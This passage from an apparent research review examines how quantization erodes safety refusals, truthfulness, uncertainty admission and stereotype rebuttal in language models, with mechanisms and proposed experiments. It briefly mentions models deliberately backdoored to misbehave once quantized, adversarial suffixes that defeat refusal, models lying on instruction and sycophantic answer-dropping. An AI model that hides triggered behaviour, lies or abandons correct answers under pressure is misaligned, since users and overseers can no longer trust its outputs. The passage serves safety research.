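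Kadadekar also measured error in what the paper calls safety-associated neurons, the 5 percent in each tested layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless requests. Their average error was 1.39 times that of the other neurons, and the ratio was above 1 in all 11 versions. This gap may reflect larger activations rather than weaker protection of safety. Neurons whose activity differs more between the two kinds of request may have larger activations in general, and larger activations tend to have larger errors. Dividing each neuron's error by the strength of its signal would make the comparison fairer.

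The ratio was higher with GPTQ than with AWQ in four of the five models that had both versions, as we would expect from the calibration argument. But without a round-to-nearest version for comparison, we can't tell whether calibration raised the ratio.

Kadadekar reports that the ratio did not predict which versions were hidden dangers, meaning that they kept their quality but refused less. It averaged 1.34 in the seven hidden dangers and 1.50 in the other four. But phrase matching showed that those four had also lost refusals, and they differed only in that their quality had fallen too. The comparison therefore shows that neuron error doesn't predict whether a quality check would catch the loss of refusals. It can't show whether neuron error predicts the loss itself, because every version in the comparison had lost some refusals.

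### Thin margins

A model might refuse a request while coming close to answering it. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) measures how close using a margin, defined as the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. The refusal is about 1.6 times as probable as the answer at a margin of 0.5, and about 20 times as probable at a margin of 3.

Suppose quantization adds a random error to the margin, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If the errors follow a bell curve, a refusal with margin m flips with probability

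$$P(\text{flip})=\Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Refusal margin | Flips at σ = 0.5 | Flips at σ = 1 | Flips at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 16% | 31% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 0.13% | 6.7% |

Removing one bit roughly doubles the rounding error, so the columns could represent three successive bit-widths. The same rounding that leaves one model's refusals intact could reverse a sixth of another model's, even if the error is not specific to refusal.

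If this is what happens, the first refusals to disappear should be those with the smallest margins in the original model, whether or not the quantizer uses calibration text. The quantized model should also refuse some borderline harmless requests that the original answered. Random errors that average zero can't flip more than half of the refusals, however large the errors are. A bigger loss requires something that pushes the model systematically toward answering, or damage so severe that it no longer responds sensibly.

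Banterhearts offers indirect evidence for thin margins. The length of the refusal direction measures how far apart harmful and harmless requests are on average. It was 4.7 in Llama 3.2 1B, which lost the most refusals, and 60.1 in Qwen2.5 7B. Versions classed as hidden dangers had significantly shorter directions than the other versions (p = 0.036). But the reported averages show that the comparison group consisted entirely of Qwen models, so the result could reflect any difference between Qwen and the rest. Activations also differ in scale between models, which makes raw lengths hard to compare. Phi-2 had the longest direction, 72.3, yet lost many refusals under GPTQ.

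### Training changes smaller than a rounding step

Safety training usually comes late and may move each weight only slightly. If that change is much smaller than a rounding step, the weight may round to the same value as it would have without safety training.

The best-known evidence comes from unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget specific material. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities. The models retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but 83 percent after 4-bit quantization. In one test on the Harry Potter novels, retention rose from 13 to about 89 percent. The main tests used round-to-nearest quantization, which doesn't use calibration text, so that text wasn't the cause.

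Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the low learning rates used in unlearning, which keep each weight update small. These rates are typically 0.00001 or less, while the developers of Llama 3 8B used a peak of 0.0003. The original and unlearned weights therefore stay close together, and quantization rounds many of them to the same values.

Rounding preserves small weight changes on average but adds a lot of noise. In the first worked example, the allowed values were about 0.127 apart. Suppose training raises a million weights by 0.001 each, and the weights are spread evenly between allowed values. Only about 0.8 percent of them will round to a different value than before, but each of those will jump by a full 0.127, so the total change is still about 1,000. Quantization has replaced many tiny adjustments with a few large ones, and whether a behavior survives depends on how well it tolerates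 the resulting noise.

Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, tested this directly with a harmless preference. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on number sequences written by a model that had been told to love pandas. The sequences never mentioned pandas, but the trained copies often named the panda as their favorite animal. Masud and Shefa then quantized the copies with two 4-bit methods, HQQ and NF4, neither of which uses calibration text. The two methods' average rounding errors differed in size by less than 4 percent.

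| Training | Probability of "panda" at 16 bits | HQQ, 4 bits | NF4, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences from the panda-loving model | 53–56% | 61–67% | 28–30% |
| Text that mentions pandas openly | 51% | 50–52% | 51–53% |
| Number sequences from a neutral model | 17% | 17% | 18% |

Both methods preserved over 99 percent of the weight change from training, measured along its original direction, but one strengthened the hidden preference and the other removed most of it. Under HQQ, the matching direction in the activations kept up to 98 percent of its strength. This resembles the refusal puzzle because behavior changed sharply while the usual internal measures showed little damage, and it happened without calibration. It is also evidence against the idea that rounding simply returns the weights to their earlier values.

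Refusal may not be as volatile. When Masud and Shefa taught the same preference openly, with text that mentioned pandas, quantization hardly affected it. Developers also teach refusal openly, through examples of refusals, so it may be more stable too. The study also covered only one preference in one model.

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DAQ* that standard quantization disproportionately damages the small weight changes left by later training. In a pilot study with an 8-bit format, a method designed to preserve the direction of those changes recovered a writing style that standard quantization had weakened. Style is a useful comparison with refusal because it affects almost every answer a chat model gives. If rounding damages whatever a model learned last, common habits from late training should suffer as much as refusals, while rare skills from pretraining should hold up better.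 The calibration argument instead predicts that rare pretraining skills should suffer along with refusals, while common habits hold up better.

Researchers have also deliberately built models that behave well until quantization triggers a hidden behavior, but this doesn't show that ordinary quantization does the same by accident.

### Outliers and the key-value cache

Refusals can also disappear when the weights don't change. When a model processes a token, each layer computes two lists of numbers for it, called a key and a value. For later tokens, the model uses the keys to determine how much information to draw from each earlier token's value. Software stores these lists in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. In long conversations, the cache can take up more memory than anything else that grows with the text, so many services quantize it.

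Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this in 11 chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They left the weights at 16 bits and rounded only the keys and values. The scale factors came from the live conversation, so no calibration text influenced the rounding. They used "calibration prompts" only to diagnose which layers and channels matter for refusal. The original and compressed versions ran through the same pipeline, which avoids the software problem in Kadadekar's comparison.

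In this test, Mistral 7B lost 15.2 percent of its refusals at 4 bits, with almost no rise in perplexity. So a loss of refusals with little rise in perplexity is not, by itself, a sign that calibration caused the loss.

Xu and colleagues propose an explanation based on outliers, the few channels with much larger activations than the rest. As with weights, one large value makes rounding coarser for every value that shares its scale factor. At 4 bits, if the largest activation is 70, a refusal signal of 4 in another channel rounds to zero, however often the signal occurs. It would survive if that channel had its own scale factor.

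To test this, they gave each group of 64 channels its own scale factor. They also tried keeping the first two layers' keys and values at 16 bits.

| Model | Bits | Refusals lost | Lost with a scale factor per 64 channels | Lost with the first two layers at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 92.0% | 2.7% | 79.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 15.2% | 7.3% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 90.3% | 88.2% | 1.9% |
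| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Gemma fits the outlier explanation very well. Finer scale factors halved the loss in Mistral but did almost nothing for Qwen, where most of the damage came from the first two layers. Qwen's lost refusals are poor evidence of anything specific to safety, because the model was badly broken in general. Even at 6 bits, its perplexity was 1,803 times the original, and its score on a test of following instructions fell from 69.5 to 16.8 percent.

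Xu and colleagues describe a second failure mode, in which refusal depends on the outlier channels. This dependence explains why finer scale factors wouldn't help, but not why refusals disappear, because a shared scale factor preserves large activations best. Xu and colleagues would diagnose this failure mode when giving every channel its own scale factor removes less than 30 percent of the flips in the most sensitive layer. Doing so removed at least 50 percent in all 11 models, so the study has no clear example of this failure mode.

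Gemma lost 0.8 percent of its refusals at 3 bits and 92 percent at 2 bits, which the paper attributes partly to narrow margins. By the earlier calculation, narrow margins should cause gradual losses that begin at higher precision, and random errors could never flip more than half of the refusals. Gemma's refusals seem more likely to have had a wide margin that held until the model stopped working properly, since its perplexity also worsened sharply at 2 bits. In one such breakdown, Yi 1.5 9B at 2 bits answered 54.9 percent of the unsafe requests it used to refuse, while its refusals of safe requests rose from 2.0 to 85.2 percent.

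The number of bits alone is a poor predictor of the risk. Qwen2.5 7B lost 0.2 percent of its refusals with a simulated 8-bit format that spaced its values evenly, but 30.3 percent with an 8-bit format available in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The second format uses five of its bits to cover a wide range of sizes and only two for precision within that range.

These results don't transfer directly to quantized weights, because most weight formats already give each small block its own scale factor, which limits the damage from outliers. If weight outliers still make the model refuse less, smaller blocks should restore refusals even with round-to-nearest quantization.

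### Recognizing danger without refusing

A quantized model might still represent a request as harmful but no longer refuse it. This would fit the evidence that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, and would explain why the internal representation of harm can appear intact in a model that has started to comply with harmful requests.

*Silent Alarm* looked for this in six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits, using the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an internal state makes available for later output. It took the top 100 words at every layer just before each answer began, then counted how many were on a fixed list of safety terms, such as "illegal", "dangerous" and "cannot", and how many were on a list of compliance terms, such as "sure" and "step". The recognition score is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous request produces more safety terms than a randomly chosen harmless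 one. A score of 0.5 means the safety-term counts don't distinguish the two kinds of request. The 320 harmless requests contained alarming words, so a model couldn't score well just by reacting to vocabulary.

The table shows the four models that developers hadn't modified to weaken or strengthen safety. The last two columns give the share of 313 dangerous requests that produced a harmful answer, as scored by a separate grading model.

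| Model | Recognition, 16 bits | Recognition, 4 bits | Harmful answers, 16 bits | Harmful answers, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.895 | 0.854 | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.973 | 0.969 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.979 | 0.973 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.975 | 2.2% | 2.2% |

Recognition barely changed except in the smallest model. Compliance terms became somewhat more associated with dangerous requests in all four models, and the paper calls increased compliance the main vulnerability of quantized models. But at 4 bits, none of the four gave more harmful answers and all refused slightly more often, so the study found no loss of refusals that the compliance signal could explain. Some compliance terms, such as "provide", also appear in polite refusals, so a stronger association needn't mean that the model was more willing to help.

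The recognition score also doesn't separate recognizing danger from preparing to refuse, a distinction this explanation depends on. Its word list includes both words for danger and words for refusing, such as "apologize". In a version of Qwen3 4B with the refusal direction removed, the score was only 0.593 at 16 bits. That model may have stopped recognizing danger, or it may have still recognized danger but stopped preparing a refusal.

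At 4 bits, this modified model's score rose to 0.679, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 90.4 to 87.5 percent. *Silent Alarm* suggests that rounding partly erased the edit that had removed refusal, much as rounding may undo unlearning. But that drop amounts to about nine requests, and the measured refusal rate stayed at zero.

Testing whether recognition outlasts refusal would require a quantized model that has clearly lost refusals. Researchers could train a classifier to detect harmful requests from the original model's activations, then apply it to the quantized model's activations on the requests it newly answers. If the classifier still detected them, the failure would lie between recognition and action. Rarity could still be the cause, because ordinary text about crime might activate recognition but not refusal, so calibration could preserve recognition without protecting refusal.

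### Experiments that would isolate rarity

Each explanation calls for a different comparison.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would favor it over rarity |
|---|---|---|
| Thin margins | Match refusals with decisions that have the same margin but are common in the calibration text | Both flip equally often |
| Small training changes | Compare a common habit from late training with a rare skill from pretraining | The common habit suffers more |
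| Outlier overlap | Give refusal-related channels their own scale factors in a round-to-nearest copy | Refusals return without any calibration text |
| Recognition without action | Apply the same harm classifier to GPTQ and round-to-nearest copies | Both still detect danger and lose refusals equally often |

Masud and Shefa used a technique that could test the calibration argument more directly. They shuffled HQQ's rounding errors within each group of 64 weights, which kept the size of every error but changed which weight received it. The panda preference, measured against the neutral models, ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times its 16-bit strength depending on the shuffle. The arrangement of errors can therefore matter a great deal even when their sizes are fixed.

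Researchers could do the same with a GPTQ model that has lost refusals. GPTQ uses the calibration text to arrange its errors so that they cancel on ordinary text. Shuffling would destroy that arrangement, so perplexity should get worse. If refusals nevertheless returned on average over many shuffles, the arrangement would be the likely cause of their loss. If refusals fell further, calibration had probably been protecting them.

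## Honesty and bias after quantization

Comparing truthfulness with refusal is another way to test whether quantization erodes refusals because they are rare. Ordinary text contains many factual statements but few refusals, so if calibration fails to preserve rare behavior, truthfulness should survive quantization better than refusal does. The evidence is too thin to confirm this. At 4 bits, most of the larger models tested keep nearly all of their truthfulness and refusal behavior. At 3 bits and below, models answer "unknown" and challenge stereotypes less often, but some of that loss seems to occur even when quantization uses no calibration text.

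### What honesty tests measure

Quantization could damage any one of four abilities without the others: retaining a fact, stating it when asked, admitting when the answer is unknown, and keeping to a correct answer when someone pushes for a false one. A model that used to name Canberra as Australia's capital and now names Sydney in every context has lost knowledge rather than honesty. The failure is one of honesty if the model still names Canberra when asked neutrally but switches to Sydney to agree with a user.

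Most tests don't distinguish dishonesty from false belief. A low score on TruthfulQA's 817 questions may only mean that the model believes the misconceptions they test. In the version with written answers, graders score truthfulness and informativeness separately, so a model that always replies "I have no comment" gets 100 percent for truthfulness and 0 for informativeness.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) controls for knowledge by comparing what a model states under pressure with its own beliefs, and labels each answer honest, lying or evasive. The 30 widely used models it tested lied 20 to 60 percent of the time under pressure. More capable models had more accurate beliefs but weren't necessarily more honest. There appear to be no published MASK scores for the same model before and after quantization.

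### Truthfulness, and lying on request

In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) tested how well seven models with 7 to 72 billion weights label statements as true or false. They used AWQ and GPTQ at 4 bits and AQLM at 2 bits. The 4-bit versions mostly scored close to the originals. On simple statements, Llama 3.1 8B scored 97.2 percent at 16 bits, 95.1 percent with AWQ and 96.8 percent with GPTQ. Its two 2-bit versions scored 85.1 and 68.5 percent.

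The largest 4-bit loss doesn't fit the calibration argument. On pairs of statements joined by "and", Qwen2.5 14B fell from 91.8 to 73.7 percent with AWQ but rose to 93.4 percent with GPTQ, although GPTQ should preserve uncommon activity less well than AWQ.

Fu and colleagues then added an instruction before each statement, telling the model that it was an honest assistant, a neutral one or a dishonest one that always lies. They tried six wordings of each. The main text of *Quantized but Deceptive?* reports that the instructions to lie often made models give false answers at 16 bits as well as at 4 and 2, but the abstract of the published version describes quantized models as "more susceptible" to misleading prompts. Obeying an explicit instruction to lie shows little about whether a model would deceive a user who wanted the truth.

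Fu and colleagues examined what the models represented internally by training classifiers on the activations just before each answer. They trained on five topics and tested on a sixth. In the upper layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the classifiers separated true from false statements almost perfectly, both at 16 bits and with 4-bit AWQ, even when the model was told to lie. As with the refusal direction, an intact internal signal didn't guarantee the right output. But the original model had the same mismatch between signal and output, so quantization didn't create it.

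### Deciding whether a question has an answer

Ordinary text rarely calls for an admission of ignorance, so if calibration erodes rarely activated behavior, it should harm this part of honesty most. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*. They made 4-bit GPTQ versions of eight models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, varying only the calibration text. They then tested each model on whether it could tell if a short passage contained the answer to a question, using SQuAD 2, a reading test that includes questions the passage doesn't answer.

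| Calibration text for GPTQ | Decisions that matched the original model's |
|---|---|
| WikiText | 74.5% |
| C4 | 75.9% |
| Questions on which the original had little doubt | 81.8% |
| Random questions and answers | 82.7% |
| Three-quarters close decisions, one-quarter general examples | 85.0% |

This is good evidence that ordinary calibration text can harm a behavior related to honesty. One model, Llama 3.2 1B, was broken, but the result doesn't depend on it. Excluding Llama raises the best mixture's average to 93.6 percent, which implies that Llama matched its original on only about 24 percent of decisions with that mixture. With WikiText, the other seven models could have averaged at most 85.1 percent, even if Llama had matched on no decisions.

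But the calibration text may mainly have needed to look like the test, with a prompt followed by an answer, so the rarity of unanswerable questions may not be the reason. Calibrating on random questions and answers closed 78 percent of the gap between WikiText and the best mixture, and calibrating on questions with little doubt closed 70 percent. Either sample could have included some unanswerable questions, though, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

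AWQ was much less sensitive to the choice of calibration text. Across the same eight models, its decisions matched the originals' between 84.0 and 85.6 percent of the time, depending on which of four samples was used. The figure for WikiText was 84.8 percent. This fits the earlier expectation that AWQ would do less harm than GPTQ. A closer match to the original didn't always mean higher accuracy, since WikiText gave AWQ the highest accuracy of the four samples on both SQuAD 2 and TruthfulQA.

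Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to fixed options. Their results may not carry over to a chat model that has to write "I don't know" in its own words.

### Confidence in wrong answers

A model can also mislead by being too sure. Testers measure this with expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. This measure is unrelated to the calibration text used in quantization. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) found that 4-bit quantization raised the error from 0.182 to 0.332 in a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, and from 0.240 to 0.284 in one with 1.7 billion. Accuracy fell while confidence stayed much the same, so the models lost knowledge without showing it, much like the small models that wrote fluent but false definitions of rare words.

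Calibration text may affect a model's confidence too. Across nine test sets, Yang and colleagues found an average confidence shift of 0.058 with GPTQ calibrated on WikiText, compared with 0.019 for NF4, which uses no calibration text. NF4 also spaces its allowed values differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of calibration text.

Part of the change could come from answers that the original model only narrowly preferred. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites Proskurina and colleagues (2024) as showing that 4-bit GPTQ lowered confidence in correct answers, most of all where the original model was already uncertain.

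Developers can easily manage some of this damage by having software withhold an answer when the model's confidence is below a threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reset the threshold separately at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The error rate stayed within its limit on a science exam, although the share of questions answered changed.

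### Giving in to pressure

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for instance by dropping a correct answer when the user objects. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) separated it from ignorance by counting only questions that a model had first answered correctly. On TruthfulQA, a Qwen model abandoned 64 percent of its correct answers in English but only 10 percent in Japanese, although it was most accurate in English. A study of quantization would have to count only questions that both the original and the quantized model first answered correctly, because otherwise it would compare them on different questions.

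No one seems to have published a study of whether quantization makes a model give in more often when someone objects to its answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compared Qwen3-4B at full precision and 4 bits as a check on another experiment, and the first answers matched on 39 of 40 questions. The model gave these answers before anyone objected, so they don't show whether the 4-bit version gives in more often.

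Sycophancy could fall after quantization. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that base models seldom drop an answer when a user objects, while every chat model tested does. If quantization partly undoes late training, it might make a model both less sycophantic and less likely to refuse.

### What changes at 3 bits

Some bias tests also measure whether a model indicates when it lacks the information to answer. BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, includes questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer. If a passage mentions a man and a woman at an engineering event, and the question is which of them is the engineer, the right answer is "unknown".

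*Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) tested three models on 12,148 such questions at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits. Each question was run with five random seeds, for a total of 911,100 records. The table gives the share of questions on which the quantized model chose the stereotyped answer at least once, counting only questions on which the 16-bit model never chose it in five tries.

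| Model | New stereotyped answers, 4 bits | New stereotyped answers, 3 bits | Rise in perplexity, 4 bits | Rise in perplexity, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |

Repeated sampling can make a model seem to change when it hasn't. A model with a 5 percent chance of choosing the stereotype on each try has a 77 percent chance of avoiding it in five tries, and a 23 percent chance of choosing it at least once in the next five. But at 8 bits only 0.1 to 0.9 percent of questions changed this way, so chance can't explain the jump at 3 bits.

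In Rath and Maliakkal's averages, the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4 to 63.1 percent at 3 bits, a loss of 13.3 points. Stereotyped answers rose by 6.7 points, so the other 6.6 must have gone to the person who didn't fit the stereotype. A model that stopped answering "unknown" and guessed at random would produce almost the same split. This suggests a simpler explanation than Rath and Maliakkal's, which is that the model returned to stereotypes learned in pretraining.

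This loss doesn't seem to require calibration. Rath and Maliakkal quantized the models with Apple's machine-learning software MLX, whose standard conversion rounds weights in groups of 64 without using calibration text.

Quantization can also make a model say "unknown" too often. Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026), in *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, tested 50 combinations of model and format. Stereotyped answers became less common in 26 of them, but in 20 of those 26 the model also said "unknown" more often when the passage contained the answer. In an 8-bit version of SmolLM2 1.7B, stereotyped answers fell by 15.1 points and unwarranted "unknown" answers rose by 16.0, while accuracy barely changed. Stereotyped answers changed in the same direction across five prompt wordings in only 14 of the 50 combinations.

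### Uncertain answers flip first

In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 quantized versions of ten models on 13 sets of bias questions. Up to 21 percent of responses flipped between biased and unbiased even where the overall score didn't change significantly. Answers the original model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. On one test, models chose "cannot answer" with near certainty, and fewer than 1 percent of responses changed. When the researchers trained a model to be less certain before quantizing it, more of its answers flipped.

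These results, like the comparison of methods, suggest that thin margins explain the changes better than rarity does. At 4 bits, round-to-nearest significantly changed 12 percent of the overall bias scores, AWQ 11 percent, and GPTQ 9 percent. If the main cause were behavior poorly represented in the calibration text, GPTQ, which uses such text, should have changed more scores than round-to-nearest, which doesn't.

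Average KL divergence is a poor indicator of changes in bias. In *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026), the 4-bit version of a model called Kev had an average divergence of only 0.005 from the 16-bit version, yet its share of "girl" answers in one gender bias test fell from 57 to 44 percent.

### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether models challenge stereotypes in their own writing, which multiple-choice questions can't show. The models answered 320 requests for advice, stories and posts in eight languages, and continued 160 English articles that opened with a stereotype. The study covered Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B at several precisions, along with Bonsai-27B, a 1-bit model that its developer had retrained from Qwen. Two other language models judged whether each response rebutted the stereotype, either by correcting it or by declining to write about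 it.

The share of article continuations with a rebuttal changed by −1.1 to +4.4 points at 4.0 bits per weight and above. It fell sharply at 2.8 bits and below.

| Version | Bits per weight | Rebuttals in articles | Rebuttals in articles, excluding repeated prompts | Rebuttals in eight languages | Largest drop in refusal or multiple-choice tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2.79 | −24.8 | −3.0 | −3.4 | Under 3 |
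| Qwen | 2.27 | −53.7 | −19.7 | Not tested | −20.0 (multiple choice) |
| Gemma | 2.22 | −27.6 | −27.5 | −13.4 | −5.7 (refusal) |
| Bonsai | 1.13 | −28.4 | −25.0 | −11.6 | −7.7 (multiple choice) |

The largest losses were in the English articles. Much of Qwen's loss came from answers that only repeated the opening, which is a failure to generate text rather than a change in how the model treats stereotypes. Gemma and Bonsai kept writing and endorsed the stereotype more often, by 17 and 20 points respectively. Gemma's measured loss of rebuttals in articles depends on the judge, at 27.6 points with Claude and 9.8 with Gemini.

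The shorter tests flagged every version that lost many rebuttals but could still write. For Gemma and Bonsai, however, scores on those tests changed much less than the number of rebuttals did. Bonsai still refused 98.8 percent of plainly harmful requests, but the share of articles it declined to continue fell from 26.1 to 2.9 percent.

### Comparison with refusal

Fu and colleagues tested the truthfulness of Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit AWQ, and Kharinaev and colleagues tested the same model's responses to unsafe questions, so the two sets of results can be roughly compared.

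| Measure | 16 bits | 4-bit AWQ | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct true-or-false labels, simple statements | 97.2% | 95.1% | 98% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 38.6% | 36.5% | 94% |
| TruthfulQA, truthful written answers | 60.1% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Safe answers to unsafe questions | 93.1% | 89.5% | 96% |

The safety loss falls within the range of the truthfulness losses, so the results for this model don't suggest that refusal is more fragile than truthfulness. The scores aren't strictly comparable, since guessing would get half of the true-or-false labels right but few of the written answers. AWQ should also do less harm if the rarity argument is right. A GPTQ version of a small model such as Llama 3.2 1B, which lost many refusals in Kadadekar's tests, would be a better test, but its truthfulness and refusal scores would need to come from the same software.

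Ferrara's results count against the rarity argument. Articles and encyclopedias often correct a false claim, while almost none refuse a request as an assistant would, so by that argument calibration on ordinary text should protect rebuttals better than refusals. In Gemma at 2.22 bits, refusals of harmful requests fell by 5.7 points, while rebuttals in articles fell by 27.6 points, or by 9.8 according to the more lenient judge. Refusals of blatantly harmful requests may have declined less because the decision to refuse has a wide margin. Correcting a stereotype partway through an article is a closer decision and also requires the model to write a coherent correction.

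## Choosing calibration data and bit-widths with safety in view

If ordinary calibration text gives refusal too little emphasis, two obvious remedies are to add harmful requests and refusals to the text or to use more bits for the weights that refusal depends on. Both have worked in some tests, but the evidence is incomplete. The clearest comparison of safety text with ordinary text used pruning instead of quantization. In the main study of protecting safety-critical weights, so many weights stayed at 16 bits that an ordinary 8-bit copy would have been smaller. The 8-bit copies also behaved more like the original models than the protected copies did.

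### Adding a safety term to the metric

The simplest distortion metric that takes safety into account has two terms:

$$D=D_{\text{ordinary}}+\lambda D_{\text{safety}}$$

D_ordinary is the usual error on ordinary text. D_safety is the same kind of error, measured on harmful requests followed by the original model's refusals. The weight λ sets how much the safety term counts. At λ = 0 the safety term has no effect, and at λ = 1 an error on an average safety token counts as much as the same error on an average ordinary token.

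Anyone can set λ by changing the calibration sample, without touching the software. If a fraction f of the tokens comes from safety text, the matrix H that weights GPTQ's errors becomes

$$H=(1-f)\,H_{\text{ordinary}}+f\,H_{\text{safety}}$$

Dividing by 1 − f doesn't change which weights are best, so this is the metric above with λ = f/(1 − f). λ is 0.11 if a tenth of the sample is safety text and 1 if half is.

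Including a small share of safety text in the calibration sample can greatly reduce the potential weight error in a rarely active safety direction. In the earlier example, a safety direction had a mean square of 0.01 on ordinary text, compared with 1 for an ordinary direction, so without damping its weight error could be 10 times as large for the same loss. Suppose the safety direction is active at strength 10 on 1 in 50 tokens of the safety text, such as the opening word of each refusal, giving it a mean square of 2 there. If safety text makes up a tenth of the sample, the combined mean square is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.209, and the weight error can be only about 2.2 times as large.

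Bit-widths respond less smoothly because they change in whole steps. Suppose two layers of equal size share an average budget of 4 bits per weight. At 4 bits, rounding layer A causes 8 units of ordinary damage and 1 unit of safety damage, while rounding layer B causes 1 unit of ordinary damage and 10 units of safety damage. Adding a bit divides a layer's damage by 4, and removing one multiplies it by 4.

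| Bits for A and B | D_ordinary | D_safety | D at λ = 0.05 | D at λ = 1 | D at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | 6 | 40.25 | 8.0 | 46.3 | 408.5 |
| 4 and 4 | 9 | 11 | 9.6 | 20.0 | 119.0 |
| 3 and 5 | 32.25 | 6.5 | 32.6 | 38.8 | 97.3 |

The program picks the row with the lowest total. At λ = 0.05, it still gives layer A more bits, as it would with no safety term. It switches to equal widths when λ passes 0.10, or when safety text makes up about 9 percent of the sample. This switch removes most of the safety damage and adds a modest amount of ordinary damage. The program gives layer B more bits only when λ passes 5.2, or when safety text makes up about 84 percent of the sample. Ordinary damage then more than triples, for a much smaller gain in safety.

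If the same layers mattered most for both kinds of text, no value of λ would change how bits are allocated across layers. This is plausible, because Wei and colleagues found that many of the weights most important for refusal also matter for ordinary tasks.

The metric also omits any behavior that appears in neither sample. For example, correcting a stereotype partway through an article might depend on layer A. When λ goes from 0 to 10, layer A drops from 5 bits to 3 and its squared error rises 16-fold, but D does not measure the harm to that behavior.

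At very low precision, removing a bit can do much more damage than the fourfold increase in squared rounding error suggests. *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role* (2026) used a program to distribute an average of 3 bits per weight across GPT-2, a small early model. The program gave some blocks only 2 bits, and perplexity reached 86.4, compared with 38.3 when every block had 3 bits and 24.4 before quantization. A safety-weighted allocation would therefore need a minimum bit-width for every layer.

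### Safety text in the calibration sample

Chhabra and Khalili's pruning test compared calibration on only safety text with calibration on only ordinary instructions, in models that had half their weights removed. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model answered, both as written and with an adversarial suffix, a string added to get around refusal.

| Model and test | Unpruned | Pruned with safety text | Pruned with ordinary instructions |
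|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, plain requests | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B, adversarial suffixes | 1% | 4% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B, plain requests | 16% | 17% | 17% |
| Llama 2 7B, adversarial suffixes | 9% | 13% | 24% |

Safety text prevented most of the extra successful attacks with suffixes, even though it left the refusal direction further from the original. General ability was only slightly lower than after pruning with ordinary instructions, with average accuracy on five standard tests down 1.7 points for Llama 2 and 0.3 points for Llama 3.

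These results probably overstate how much the safety text helps. The calibration and test requests were different but came from the same collection, AdvBench. Llama 2 generated all the refusals, including those used to prune Llama 3. Chhabra and Khalili also counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, and a model pruned to preserve Llama 2's stock refusals might retain those phrases better than its ability to judge when to refuse.

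They also didn't test whether the pruned models refused more harmless requests. The metric D counts any departure from the original model as an error, so extra refusals don't lower it. But if the safety text contains only harmful requests, the compressed model could start refusing harmless ones without raising D_safety. Adding harmless requests that sound dangerous, paired with the original model's helpful answers, would guard against this.

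Chhabra and Khalili calibrated AWQ only on the Pile, so they didn't repeat the comparison for quantization. Chen and colleagues varied the safety of their example texts, but they trained the models on those texts. The closest evidence on quantization concerns ordinary skills. In *Task-Circuit Quantization*, Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025) quantized Llama 3 8B Instruct with GPTQ, calibrating on either C4 or examples of the task they would test.

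| Test and calibration text | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad exam (MMLU), C4 | 24.6% | 45.7% | 62.3% | 66.5% |
| Broad exam (MMLU), exam questions | 26.7% | 56.3% | 63.0% | 66.6% |
| School math (GSM8K), C4 | 2.0% | 17.5% | 62.6% | 72.5% |
| School math (GSM8K), math problems | 2.9% | 52.0% | 65.0% | 72.6% |

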